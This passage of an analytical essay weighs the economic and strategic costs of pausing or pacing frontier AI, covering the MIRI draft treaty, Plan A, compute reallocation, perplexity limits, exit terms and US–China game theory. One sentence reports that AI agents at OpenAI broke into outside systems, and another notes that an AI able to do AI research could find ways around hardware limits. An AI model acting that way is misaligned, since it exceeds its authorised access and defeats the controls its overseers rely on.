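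Discounting the future less can favour either pausing or proceeding. In Jones's model with γ at 2, unlimited wealth justifies a 7.1% risk of extinction. Giving more weight to the future lowers this to 3.1%, because a catastrophe would destroy more that people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

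The medical assumption probably deserves the most doubt. It accounts for most of the difference between the first row and the fourth, and it depends on AI doing something no medicine has done. Someone who expects frontier AI to bring faster growth and ordinary medical progress should accept a pause that achieves much less than Bostrom would require.

### When a pause has other effects

These calculations treat a pause only as a delay. In practice it would have other effects, and Bostrom lists 14 ways it, or the campaign for it, could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research.

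A temporary pause might also become permanent. On the existing-people view, losing superintelligence forever would be almost as bad as extinction, because people would get only 40 of a possible 1,400 years. A 5% chance of a pause never ending would be nearly as bad for them as a 5% risk of extinction, and could cancel out the pause's benefits. Someone who cares about distant generations would worry less, because a later generation could lift a ban but could not undo extinction.

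A pause with an exemption for national security could be especially harmful. Civilians would go without the next models while armed forces kept building them, and Bostrom expects such work to be more secretive and more focused on destructive uses. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

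## How much of the cost can the terms of a pause avoid?

The loss to civilians under a limited agreement like the one Bostrom would consider depends on how long the suspension lasts and how much more they can get out of existing models.

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, posted in September, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) complained of finding no good analysis of this question and listed what people could still improve during a freeze. They could fine-tune existing models with a small fraction of the original computing power, and write better harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Companies could reorganise their work around AI, and engineers could run the data centres more efficiently. Rodriguez and Cox, in a forum post on *AI 2040: Plan A*, wrote that a freeze at today's level would probably lead to a transformation on the scale of the internet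 over 20 years. Their forecast is an opinion, but it fits the slow adoption found in the business surveys.

### Why the cost starts low and rises

Suppose each generation of models eventually adds 10% to output, with the gain building evenly over the ten years firms take to put it fully to use. Without a pause, a new generation would arrive every two years. The gains below are percentages of initial output.

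| Years since the pause began | Gain from existing models | Gain if new models had kept coming | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| 8 | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 20% |

A pause causes no loss in its first two years, because the next model would not have arrived yet. The loss from an eight-year pause is six times the loss from a four-year pause. After ten years, firms have finished putting the existing models to use, and the gains from them stop growing.

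The example understates the early losses in some industries. A software company with tools already built around one model can switch to a better one in an afternoon, so its losses from a pause would begin on the day the better model would have come out. A hospital still working out how to let AI read its records would lose nothing for a while.

A long freeze would also reduce the gains from existing models. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop, firms invent new uses partly because they expect the core technology to improve. Suppose a start-up could build a legal assistant for $5 million. The product would earn only $3 million with today's models, because lawyers would have to correct too many mistakes, but $10 million with the next model. If the next model were two years away, the start-up would build the assistant now and some lawyers would use the imperfect version in the meantime, but nobody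 would build it if the wait were 15 years. In the table, if firms halved their efforts from the fifth year on, existing models would have added 7% by the tenth year instead of 10%, and the loss would be 23%.

A short pause might instead lead some firms to adopt AI software sooner. A manager who fears that next spring's model will make this year's software obsolete has a reason to wait, and a pause would remove that reason. It is hard to say how common such managers are. They probably matter most in the first year or two, which is another reason to expect the cost to start low.

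### The MIRI draft

The strictest of the detailed proposals is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat less than the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would not need permission. A run at that limit takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

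People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Further training of those models could not exceed 10^23 operations. That limit would let a hospital adapt a model to its own records while preventing an AI company from making one much more capable through extensive further training.

The draft also allows carve-outs, which are activities that an agreement expressly leaves free. The treaty's technical body could approve larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other work it considered safe. The United States and China could each veto its decisions, so an American company could train a large medical model only if China did not object.

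These terms protect many present uses of AI and some future ones. They do little to limit the cost that grows with time, because the drafters want a halt that could last decades. The drafters concede that the plan gives up beneficial capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

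The drafters also have a cost-related reason to start early. The longer governments wait, the less of the existing technology they may be able to leave unrestricted. If developers train a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to restrict its use as well as further training. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research, since it could find ways around the limits on hardware. The drafters wrote this before Claude was producing most of Anthropic's code. A government adopting the draft today might have to control how AI companies use their own existing models, though it could still leave use by hospitals and law firms unrestricted.

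### Plan A's fast slowdown

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach to cost in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which delays the long halt until AI has surpassed top human experts. The plan starts with a brief halt, during which data centres would probably only run existing models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The AI Futures Project says that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, instead of 2040. Thomas Larsen, who works on the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

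The group expects very fast growth during this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments would issue tradable permits for computing power to keep the economy from more than doubling each year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, and a citizens' dividend would share out the proceeds. A reader of the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. (The footnote has "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader took to be a slip.)

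Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will reach even 10% a year, would not accept these figures. Even if the figures are right, Plan A still has a cost. According to the same footnote, output would grow still more without the limits, and the cost is the difference. But people who are 200 times richer would gain little from becoming richer still, so the plan would preserve most of what matters to civilians, with the possible exception of cures that only superintelligence could find.

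Plan A keeps these benefits by allowing AI that the MIRI drafters would never permit. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan. The MIRI drafters call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Supporters of Plan A reply that a complete and permanent pause would probably collapse within a few years or decades, and that the race would then resume, perhaps between governments on worse terms. The longer such a pause lasted, the more time a secret project would have to succeed. If Plan A's supporters are right, the stricter treaty might give up more benefits without being much safer.

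### Moving chips from research to customers

Companies can also slow their research while continuing to sell AI. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he feared authoritarian states would build it first. Anthropic has so far taken small steps. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Civilians lose little from this, since customers who want something better can try a competitor's model.

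A larger slowdown would need a rule that every company follows. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish every two weeks how they divide their compute, meaning their chips and data centres. In their example, a company without pacing uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable and about a fifth to serve customers. With pacing, those shares become 20% and 51%. If the company had 100,000 chips, about 30,000 would move to serving customers. Prices might fall and queues would shorten, so civilians could be better off in the first year.

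Cutting research compute by 70% would not necessarily cut progress by 70%, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. Civilians would therefore lose less future improvement than the 70% figure suggests, but supporters of slowing down would also gain less time.

Such a rule depends on deciding which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They want to exempt some work so that companies can put the freed compute into safety and outside customers can keep using the models. They would also exempt narrow product development, such as improving a tool for a particular job. But they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. If the boundaries prove too hard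 to police, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow product and safety work, in which case the civilian uses nearest to the frontier would lose their protection first.

### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, would limit the models themselves instead of the resources that go into them. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower number means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text.

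Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures. But perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool, but thinks a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would need to address.

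A limit on pretraining alone could miss much of AI progress, as OpenAI's history shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A pretraining limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress. Scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, so a limit today would restrict more.

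Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the gap using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of many tests rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once companies have a reason to focus entirely on the stages that the limit doesn't cover. Companies could also worsen their models' perplexity on purpose without making them less capable, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

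These weaknesses are partly an advantage for civilians. Models learn much of their coding and problem-solving through reinforcement learning, so programmers and scientists would keep getting better tools under a perplexity limit.

### Would today's AI keep getting cheaper?

Many people who would benefit from existing models can't afford to use them heavily. A school might be able to give every pupil an AI tutor if the price fell by 90%. For such users, a cheaper version of today's model may be worth more than a better one at today's price.

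The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that it falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own. At the threefold yearly rate, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in two years and 3.7 × 10^23 in three.

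But a method that trains today's model with a third of the compute also trains a better model with the same compute as today. After three years, a developer could legally build that 10^25 model under an unchanged limit of 10^24. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into training methods as well as the size of runs, but the research restriction would also prevent much of the fall in cost. The drafters fear that without it, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those too.

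Under a perplexity limit, a company could use a better method to reach the permitted score more cheaply, but not to go beyond it. Training costs could keep falling as fast as before. But more companies and countries could then afford to train models right at the limit, and inspectors would have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones.

| Design | Better general models | Cheaper versions of today's models |
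|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Almost none, apart from carve-outs | Few, mostly from running models more efficiently |
| Plan A | Yes, up to a rising ceiling | Yes |
| Limit on research compute | Yes, more slowly | Yes, perhaps more slowly |
| Perplexity limit | Yes, through later stages of training | Yes |

Some savings would still be possible even under the MIRI draft. Data centres can reuse computation that many requests have in common and leave fewer chips idle. Neither makes a model more capable, so a narrowly written research ban could allow both.

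### How a pause ends

Because the cost of a pause grows faster than its length, the terms for ending one may matter more than any carve-out. In the example at the start of this section, ending an eight-year pause after four years would reduce the final loss from 12% of output to 2%. Existing treaties offer little guidance on such terms. Finke examined agreements including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Their terms for ending mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

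This omission does little harm in weapons bans, since nobody suffers if a ban on germ warfare lasts longer than necessary. A pause on AI that outlasted the danger would keep depriving people of money and medicine. Finke therefore ranks accuracy as the most important quality of an exit condition, followed by preserving members' freedom to leave and then ease of checking. An accurate condition is one that is met when development has actually become safe.

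These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but five years may be too few or too many. The MIRI drafters would wait until the safety field has a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that its methods work. That test is closer to whether AI can be built safely, but a government that disliked the experts' conclusion could dispute it. Finke also considers a list of research problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Solutions to these would be easier to judge, though AI companies might solve them without making AI safer.

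Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would set a fixed period and create a new organisation on its first day. By the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue, and members could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. Governments could then raise the limit on training in steps instead of removing it all at once. The compromise lets governments sign before anyone knows what safety requires, but it leaves the length of the pause open. If the organisation set conditions that nobody could meet, the fixed period would become indefinite.

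A credible end date would also help with the incentive problem. If better models were due in three years, the start-up would still build its legal assistant, because the product could lose money until then and still be worth having afterwards.

### The jump at the end

If developers know when a pause will end, they can also prepare for that date. Finke notes that companies confident of its expiry could spend the last months getting ready to expand, and that preventing this would take further limits in the agreement, which are harder to enforce. The build-up of chips and algorithms that worried Bostrom is often called an overhang.

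The jump could be large. Three years of research at the historical rate would make each unit of computation 27 times as effective. If the world's stock of chips had also quadrupled, the first big training run after the pause could achieve what would now take 108 times the computing power of today's biggest runs. Safety researchers would have spent three years studying models that were suddenly far out of date.

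A ban on research would remove the factor of 27 and leave the factor of four. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would spread out the rest if governments resisted pressure to raise it quickly. Pacing reduces the problem because new models keep appearing and researchers can study each in turn. Governments could also shut down existing chips and the factories that make them. The MIRI drafters estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. They decided against a shutdown because hospitals and firms need those chips to run the models that the treaty lets them keep.

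The objection that ideas and chips would accumulate during a pause, and that AI would then advance suddenly, is serious, but it conflicts with the highest estimates of what a pause would cost. Those estimates assume that the economy never makes up the lost growth, whereas a sudden advance would deliver much of the delayed benefit. Opponents can reasonably raise either objection, but both can't fully apply to the same pause. A slower restart would be safer, but it would increase the permanent loss.

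### Carve-outs as loopholes

An exemption for medicine would be very valuable, because much of the benefit of AI may come from longer lives. It is easy to define for a narrow model, such as one that finds tumours in scans but can't write software or plan an attack. But a model that advises doctors has to read ordinary language, reason about unfamiliar cases and keep up with research in chemistry and statistics. A company that trained one with ten times the permitted computation would therefore have built something close to a frontier model, even if it described the model as medical.

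Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could examine the training data and code, require approved methods and stop a run that showed worrying abilities. These powers would make it harder to lie about a model's purpose, but they would also expose trade secrets to monitors from a rival country. Inspection would work best for models trained only on scans or road traffic. Inspectors could rely less on a medical model's stated purpose as the model became broader.

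A company could also evade pacing by describing capabilities research as safety work, or by having another firm do it on outside chips. Dean and Larsen would have each company describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as harmless. They admit that their basic method could not withstand companies determined to get around it, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even then. For a company allowed to spend 20% of its compute on capabilities research, an error of six percentage points would mean nearly a third more of that research than the rules permit, which would weaken the slowdown but not defeat it.

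Even if everyone observed the carve-outs honestly, they would preserve military capability along with civilian benefits. Under pacing, the half of a company's chips that serves customers could be used for an air force as well as an airline. A perplexity limit would let companies train a model for hacking in the same way they train it for programming. Plan A would preserve the most of both, since AI that outperforms the best human experts could design weapons as well as drugs. The MIRI draft would keep both armed forces closest to their current capabilities, but it would also hold back the most civilian progress.

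Exempting narrow systems can improve these terms a little. A tumour detector is far more useful to patients than to an army, although software that drives a taxi could also drive a supply truck. But most of the value that economists hope for comes from general models. If a government wants a pause on those models to stop its rival's military AI from improving, it has to accept that its own hospitals and laboratories will also wait for better models.

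## Who would bear the cost, and would rival states accept it?

A government that accepts this loss will also want to know how much its rival is giving up. That depends partly on chips, because a country can benefit from existing models during a pause only if it has the computing power to run them.

### An uneven loss

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of AI computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. China has about four times as many people, so the United States has more than 25 times as much capacity per person. Under a pause, American companies and their shareholders would lose the most profit from new models, but American hospitals and firms could also get the most use out of existing ones.

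Chinese companies would have fewer frontier profits to lose, but their customers would be less able to wait. A shortage of chips limits how widely China can use AI at home and, as RAND notes, how much of it China can sell abroad. In return, a pause would protect China from the risk that a short American lead grows into lasting dominance.

The terms of the pause matter too. A freeze would stop each country where it stood, so China would remain some months behind for as long as the pause lasted. A common ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Washington would presumably prefer the freeze and Beijing the ceiling. The MIRI draft sets the same limit on training compute for everyone, but frontier models have already exceeded that limit, so in practice it would work as a freeze.

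By RAND's figures, countries other than the United States and China have about 11% of capacity between them. Most would have to wait for better American or Chinese models, with little influence over the terms. In the MIRI draft, for example, only the United States and China have a veto. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that many American policymakers treat the AI race as having a single winner, which it says matters greatly for the rest of the world because American and Chinese companies are so far ahead.

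### What other countries could get in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee access to existing models. That guarantee would have some value, because foreign users learned from the American order of June 2026 that they can't count on access.

Suppose today's models have added 0.2% to a country's output, but would add 1% if its schools and clinics could afford to use them. The next generation would add another 0.5%. If cheap access under the agreement raised the gain from today's models to 0.8%, the country would gain 0.6% and forgo the 0.5% from the next generation. It would come out 0.1% ahead, provided it wouldn't have gotten cheap access anyway. Companies could supply some of that access using chips freed up by a limit on research.

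Rich countries could also compensate poorer ones directly for the cost of a pause. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to phase out CFCs, and a 1990 amendment set up a fund to cover their costs. But refrigerator makers knew what a substitute cost, whereas nobody could calculate what a country had lost in drugs that chemists hadn't discovered.

Countries would value access that the United States could withdraw in a dispute less than models they could download and keep, though nobody could recall downloaded models if someone misused them. Sharing benefits would also give the provider more influence. Since the United States has far more chips to share, China might see a generous American offer as another way to extend the American lead. Neither money nor access would give other countries a say over when the pause ended, and having a say would matter more to them the longer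 the pause lasted.

### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Carlsmith thinks the two leading powers may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, so both build even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, so they need confidence in each other more than penalties.

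In Carlsmith's example, a government expects a 50% chance of extinction if its own country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. If the rival rushes, the government has a reason to rush too, since winning would lower the risk and give it more influence over the world if humanity survives. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk.

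Whether that is worth it depends on how much the government values leading. Suppose it values a world led by its own country at 100, a shared one at 80 and one led by its rival at 60. (These values are illustrative and aren't Carlsmith's.) If the rival holds back, building is worth 50 (50% of 100) and holding back is worth 72 (90% of 80). If the rival races, staying out is worth 24 (40% of 60) and joining, with an even chance of winning, is worth 37. The government should therefore do whatever its rival does, which makes this a stag hunt.

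The situation would become a prisoner's dilemma if the government valued a world led by its rival at less than about 11, and still valued a shared world halfway between that and a world it led itself. It would then rather take a 50% risk of extinction than share power at a 10% risk. This is an extreme preference, though some officials may hold it.

In a stag hunt, expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each government announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will race. Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second racer adds so much risk that a government does best to stay out even if its rival races. But governments may be wrong about the danger, and one that doesn't believe in it may race whatever its rival does and may not even want an agreement.

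### Adding civilian gains

Large civilian gains can change which game the two countries are playing. Suppose better medicine and faster growth are worth G to each country if the technology is built and the world survives, no matter who builds it. Each country loses all of G under a permanent ban and a fifth of it under a temporary pause. The other figures stay the same.

| Civilian gain (G) | Both refrain forever | Both pause, then build | Build alone | Both race | Stay out while the rival builds |
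|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 50 | 37 | 24 |
| 70 | 72 | 122 | 85 | 69 | 52 |
| 140 | 72 | 173 | 120 | 100 | 80 |

A permanent ban is a stag hunt in the top row. In the middle row it is a prisoner's dilemma, because building alone is worth more (85) than refraining (72). In the bottom row both countries would rather race than refrain, so they have nothing to negotiate. Even if a permanent ban removed all the risk, it would be worth only 80, which wouldn't change the game in the middle or bottom row.

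A temporary pause remains a stag hunt in every row of the table, and its advantage over building alone grows with the civilian gain, G. A country that builds alone has a 50% chance of surviving to enjoy G, while a country that pauses has a 90% chance of enjoying the four-fifths of G that remain after the delay. The expected gain is therefore 72% of G from pausing and 50% from building alone. Larger civilian gains favour a pause as long as the delay loses less than about 44% of them.

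This result depends on the government believing Carlsmith's risks. Suppose it thought building carried a 12% risk whoever did it. With no civilian gains, it would prefer mutual restraint to a race, by 72 to 70. In the middle row, it would prefer the race, by 132 to 122. When the civilian gains are large, a government has to be more worried about catastrophe before it will sign.

### Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause could last once two countries had agreed on it. Gan starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would cheat if nobody were watching.

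In Gan's model, the follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. It starts six months behind, and 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader then has up to 12 months to notice and restart. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If the rival catches the cheating in time, the two countries end up in an open race. When the chance of being caught in time is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 2.5 (68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0), the same as for complying.

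At the start of the pause, monitoring good enough to provide that 32% costs each country 0.86. But companies keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. Inspectors then have less time to achieve the same chance of catching it, so monitoring costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
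|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, even though neither country's models have improved. Changing a single assumption can move that date a lot.

| Change | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
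| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | They would never start |

With cheap monitoring, the agreement can effectively last for the whole 36-month pause that Gan considers, because a country that cheated after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. In Gan's example, shared safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, so both countries have more to lose by cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which leaves too little time to respond unless monitoring is cheap. Plan A's halt would last five years or more, so it would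 need much better terms than those in Gan's basic example.

These dates are illustrative and rest on some generous assumptions. Monitoring that catches only 32% of cheats in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government afraid of catastrophe would probably want more. Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but not the military secrets it might reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the simulated race, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader wouldn't resume it even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to do so isn't believable.

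Gan also assumes that the follower's catching up with the frozen leader is decisive, which works against an agreement. But in the simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends, because its research is much faster.

Gan takes each country's payoffs as given, so the model includes civilian losses only by assumption. Developing AI costs each country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, so a pause saves 0.6, much as the naval treaty saved the price of battleships. The model assigns survival the same value with or without better AI. Any loss to patients or firms from a pause would have to be included in the 0.2 cost of pausing.

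In Gan's formula, if the pause caused each country's civilians to lose another 0.1, the agreement would last a little under 12 months instead of almost 19. If they lost another 0.25, a tenth of the value of complying, the two countries would never start. A larger loss makes each country less willing to pay for monitoring and more tempted to cheat. Either country can refuse to sign, so the agreement has to satisfy the one with more to lose.

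### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States could slow its AI research and keep using AI without losing its lead to China. Parrack considers a research lead of a few months less important than a compute advantage of about nine to one.

A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories' models are equally capable. It could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and put the rest into safety and security.

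The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in the armed forces. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same quantity, the United States would have 17 times as much left over. That figure appears to assume only one American research programme. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 14.

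Parrack adds that a slower pace might not delay progress much overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents broke into outside systems. American laboratories could also use the time to guard against espionage, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the models overnight.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to match the Americans. If the nine American units were split equally among four companies and China pooled its one unit, each American company would have only 2.25 times China's compute. By the same rule of thumb, its research would be about 1.5 times as fast as China's, instead of 1.9 times. However,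 CSIS expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need millions of chips if current trends continue, which would make pooling harder.

Export controls might also fail. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. By November 2026, though, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Parrack also considers the danger that the United States loses its lead by accident. A country that slows down to just above its rival's speed has to know that speed, and secret Chinese projects would make this difficult.

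Vagle (2026) agrees in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who say pacing would let China win the AI race misjudge Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when it had fewer.

Parrack makes a reasonably strong case on relative gains but doesn't count the absolute gains that Americans would lose if better medicines arrived later. The case applies best to pacing, because under a full pause the United States couldn't use its faster research to stay ahead, though it would keep its advantage in running existing models.

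### Why China might refuse a freeze

Chinese officials could conclude from the same figures that a pause on equal terms might leave China permanently behind. During a freeze, the value of AI would come mainly from running existing models, and China has about a ninth of the chips for doing so. American companies could also restart with more compute when the freeze ended.

The history of arms control may not reassure rival states. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts how its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up to nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

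In Gan's model, an unequal deal could shorten an agreement. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the future, whether they cooperate or race, and both would comply until month 18.9. If the leader expects 60%, both would comply only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from complying. If the follower expects 55%, both would comply until month 25.7.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to threaten "throttling" and offer to give it up in exchange for a mutual pacing deal. Chips are an obvious target for throttling, since Washington already restricts their sale. China would have more reason to accept a deal if it expected to fall further behind without one.

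This economic pressure works only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry out its threat and would ease the pressure after a deal. The second may be harder to believe. If Washington wants to slow China's AI whatever Beijing does, China gains nothing by agreeing. AI Frontiers suggests a chip policy that might serve as an inducement. The United States would tie the quality of its chip exports to that of China's own chips, maintaining a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one. Like the naval tonnage ratios of 1922, this would preserve the countries' relative positions, and China might resent it as Japan resented the ratios.

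In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it defends its compute advantage. Gan's results partly support this, because a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more time. But if the advantage convinces China that it would lose under any agreement, China has less reason to sign one.

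### The sceptics

Some doubt that China would keep an agreement even on good terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is unlikely to make robust commitments and keep them. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement from the US and Chinese presidents' meeting in Washington that September.

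In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian ones would continue, because AI had so much economic and military value and nobody had a way to enforce a halt.

This argument is strongest against a permanent ban. In the earlier table, civilian gains made such a ban unattractive to both countries, but larger gains made a temporary pause more attractive. This favors a pause only if both governments think the danger is real and the pause will end, and Amodei could fairly reply that nobody has shown either.

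His position has since changed, but only partly. In June his company proposed a verified option to pause, and in September he called for a slowdown, but in November he still rejected a pause. He now accepts that rivals might slow down together if they can verify it. A slowdown would sacrifice less of the economic value that he thought no state would surrender.

### The talks in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Before the first, in Beijing in May, Bessent said weaponisation and runaway AI were risks that needed their attention, according to Townhall. At the second, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could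 stop problems from escalating. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the governments to discuss pacing itself, and how to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

The November plans were more modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the two countries would use a new dialogue on "superintelligence" in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, while continuing to compete.

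Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's objection was about harm to civilian innovation, and it applies much more to a pause than to a limit on weapons.

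The presidents did agree that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it takes nothing away from civilians and doesn't limit how capable either country's models may become. Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

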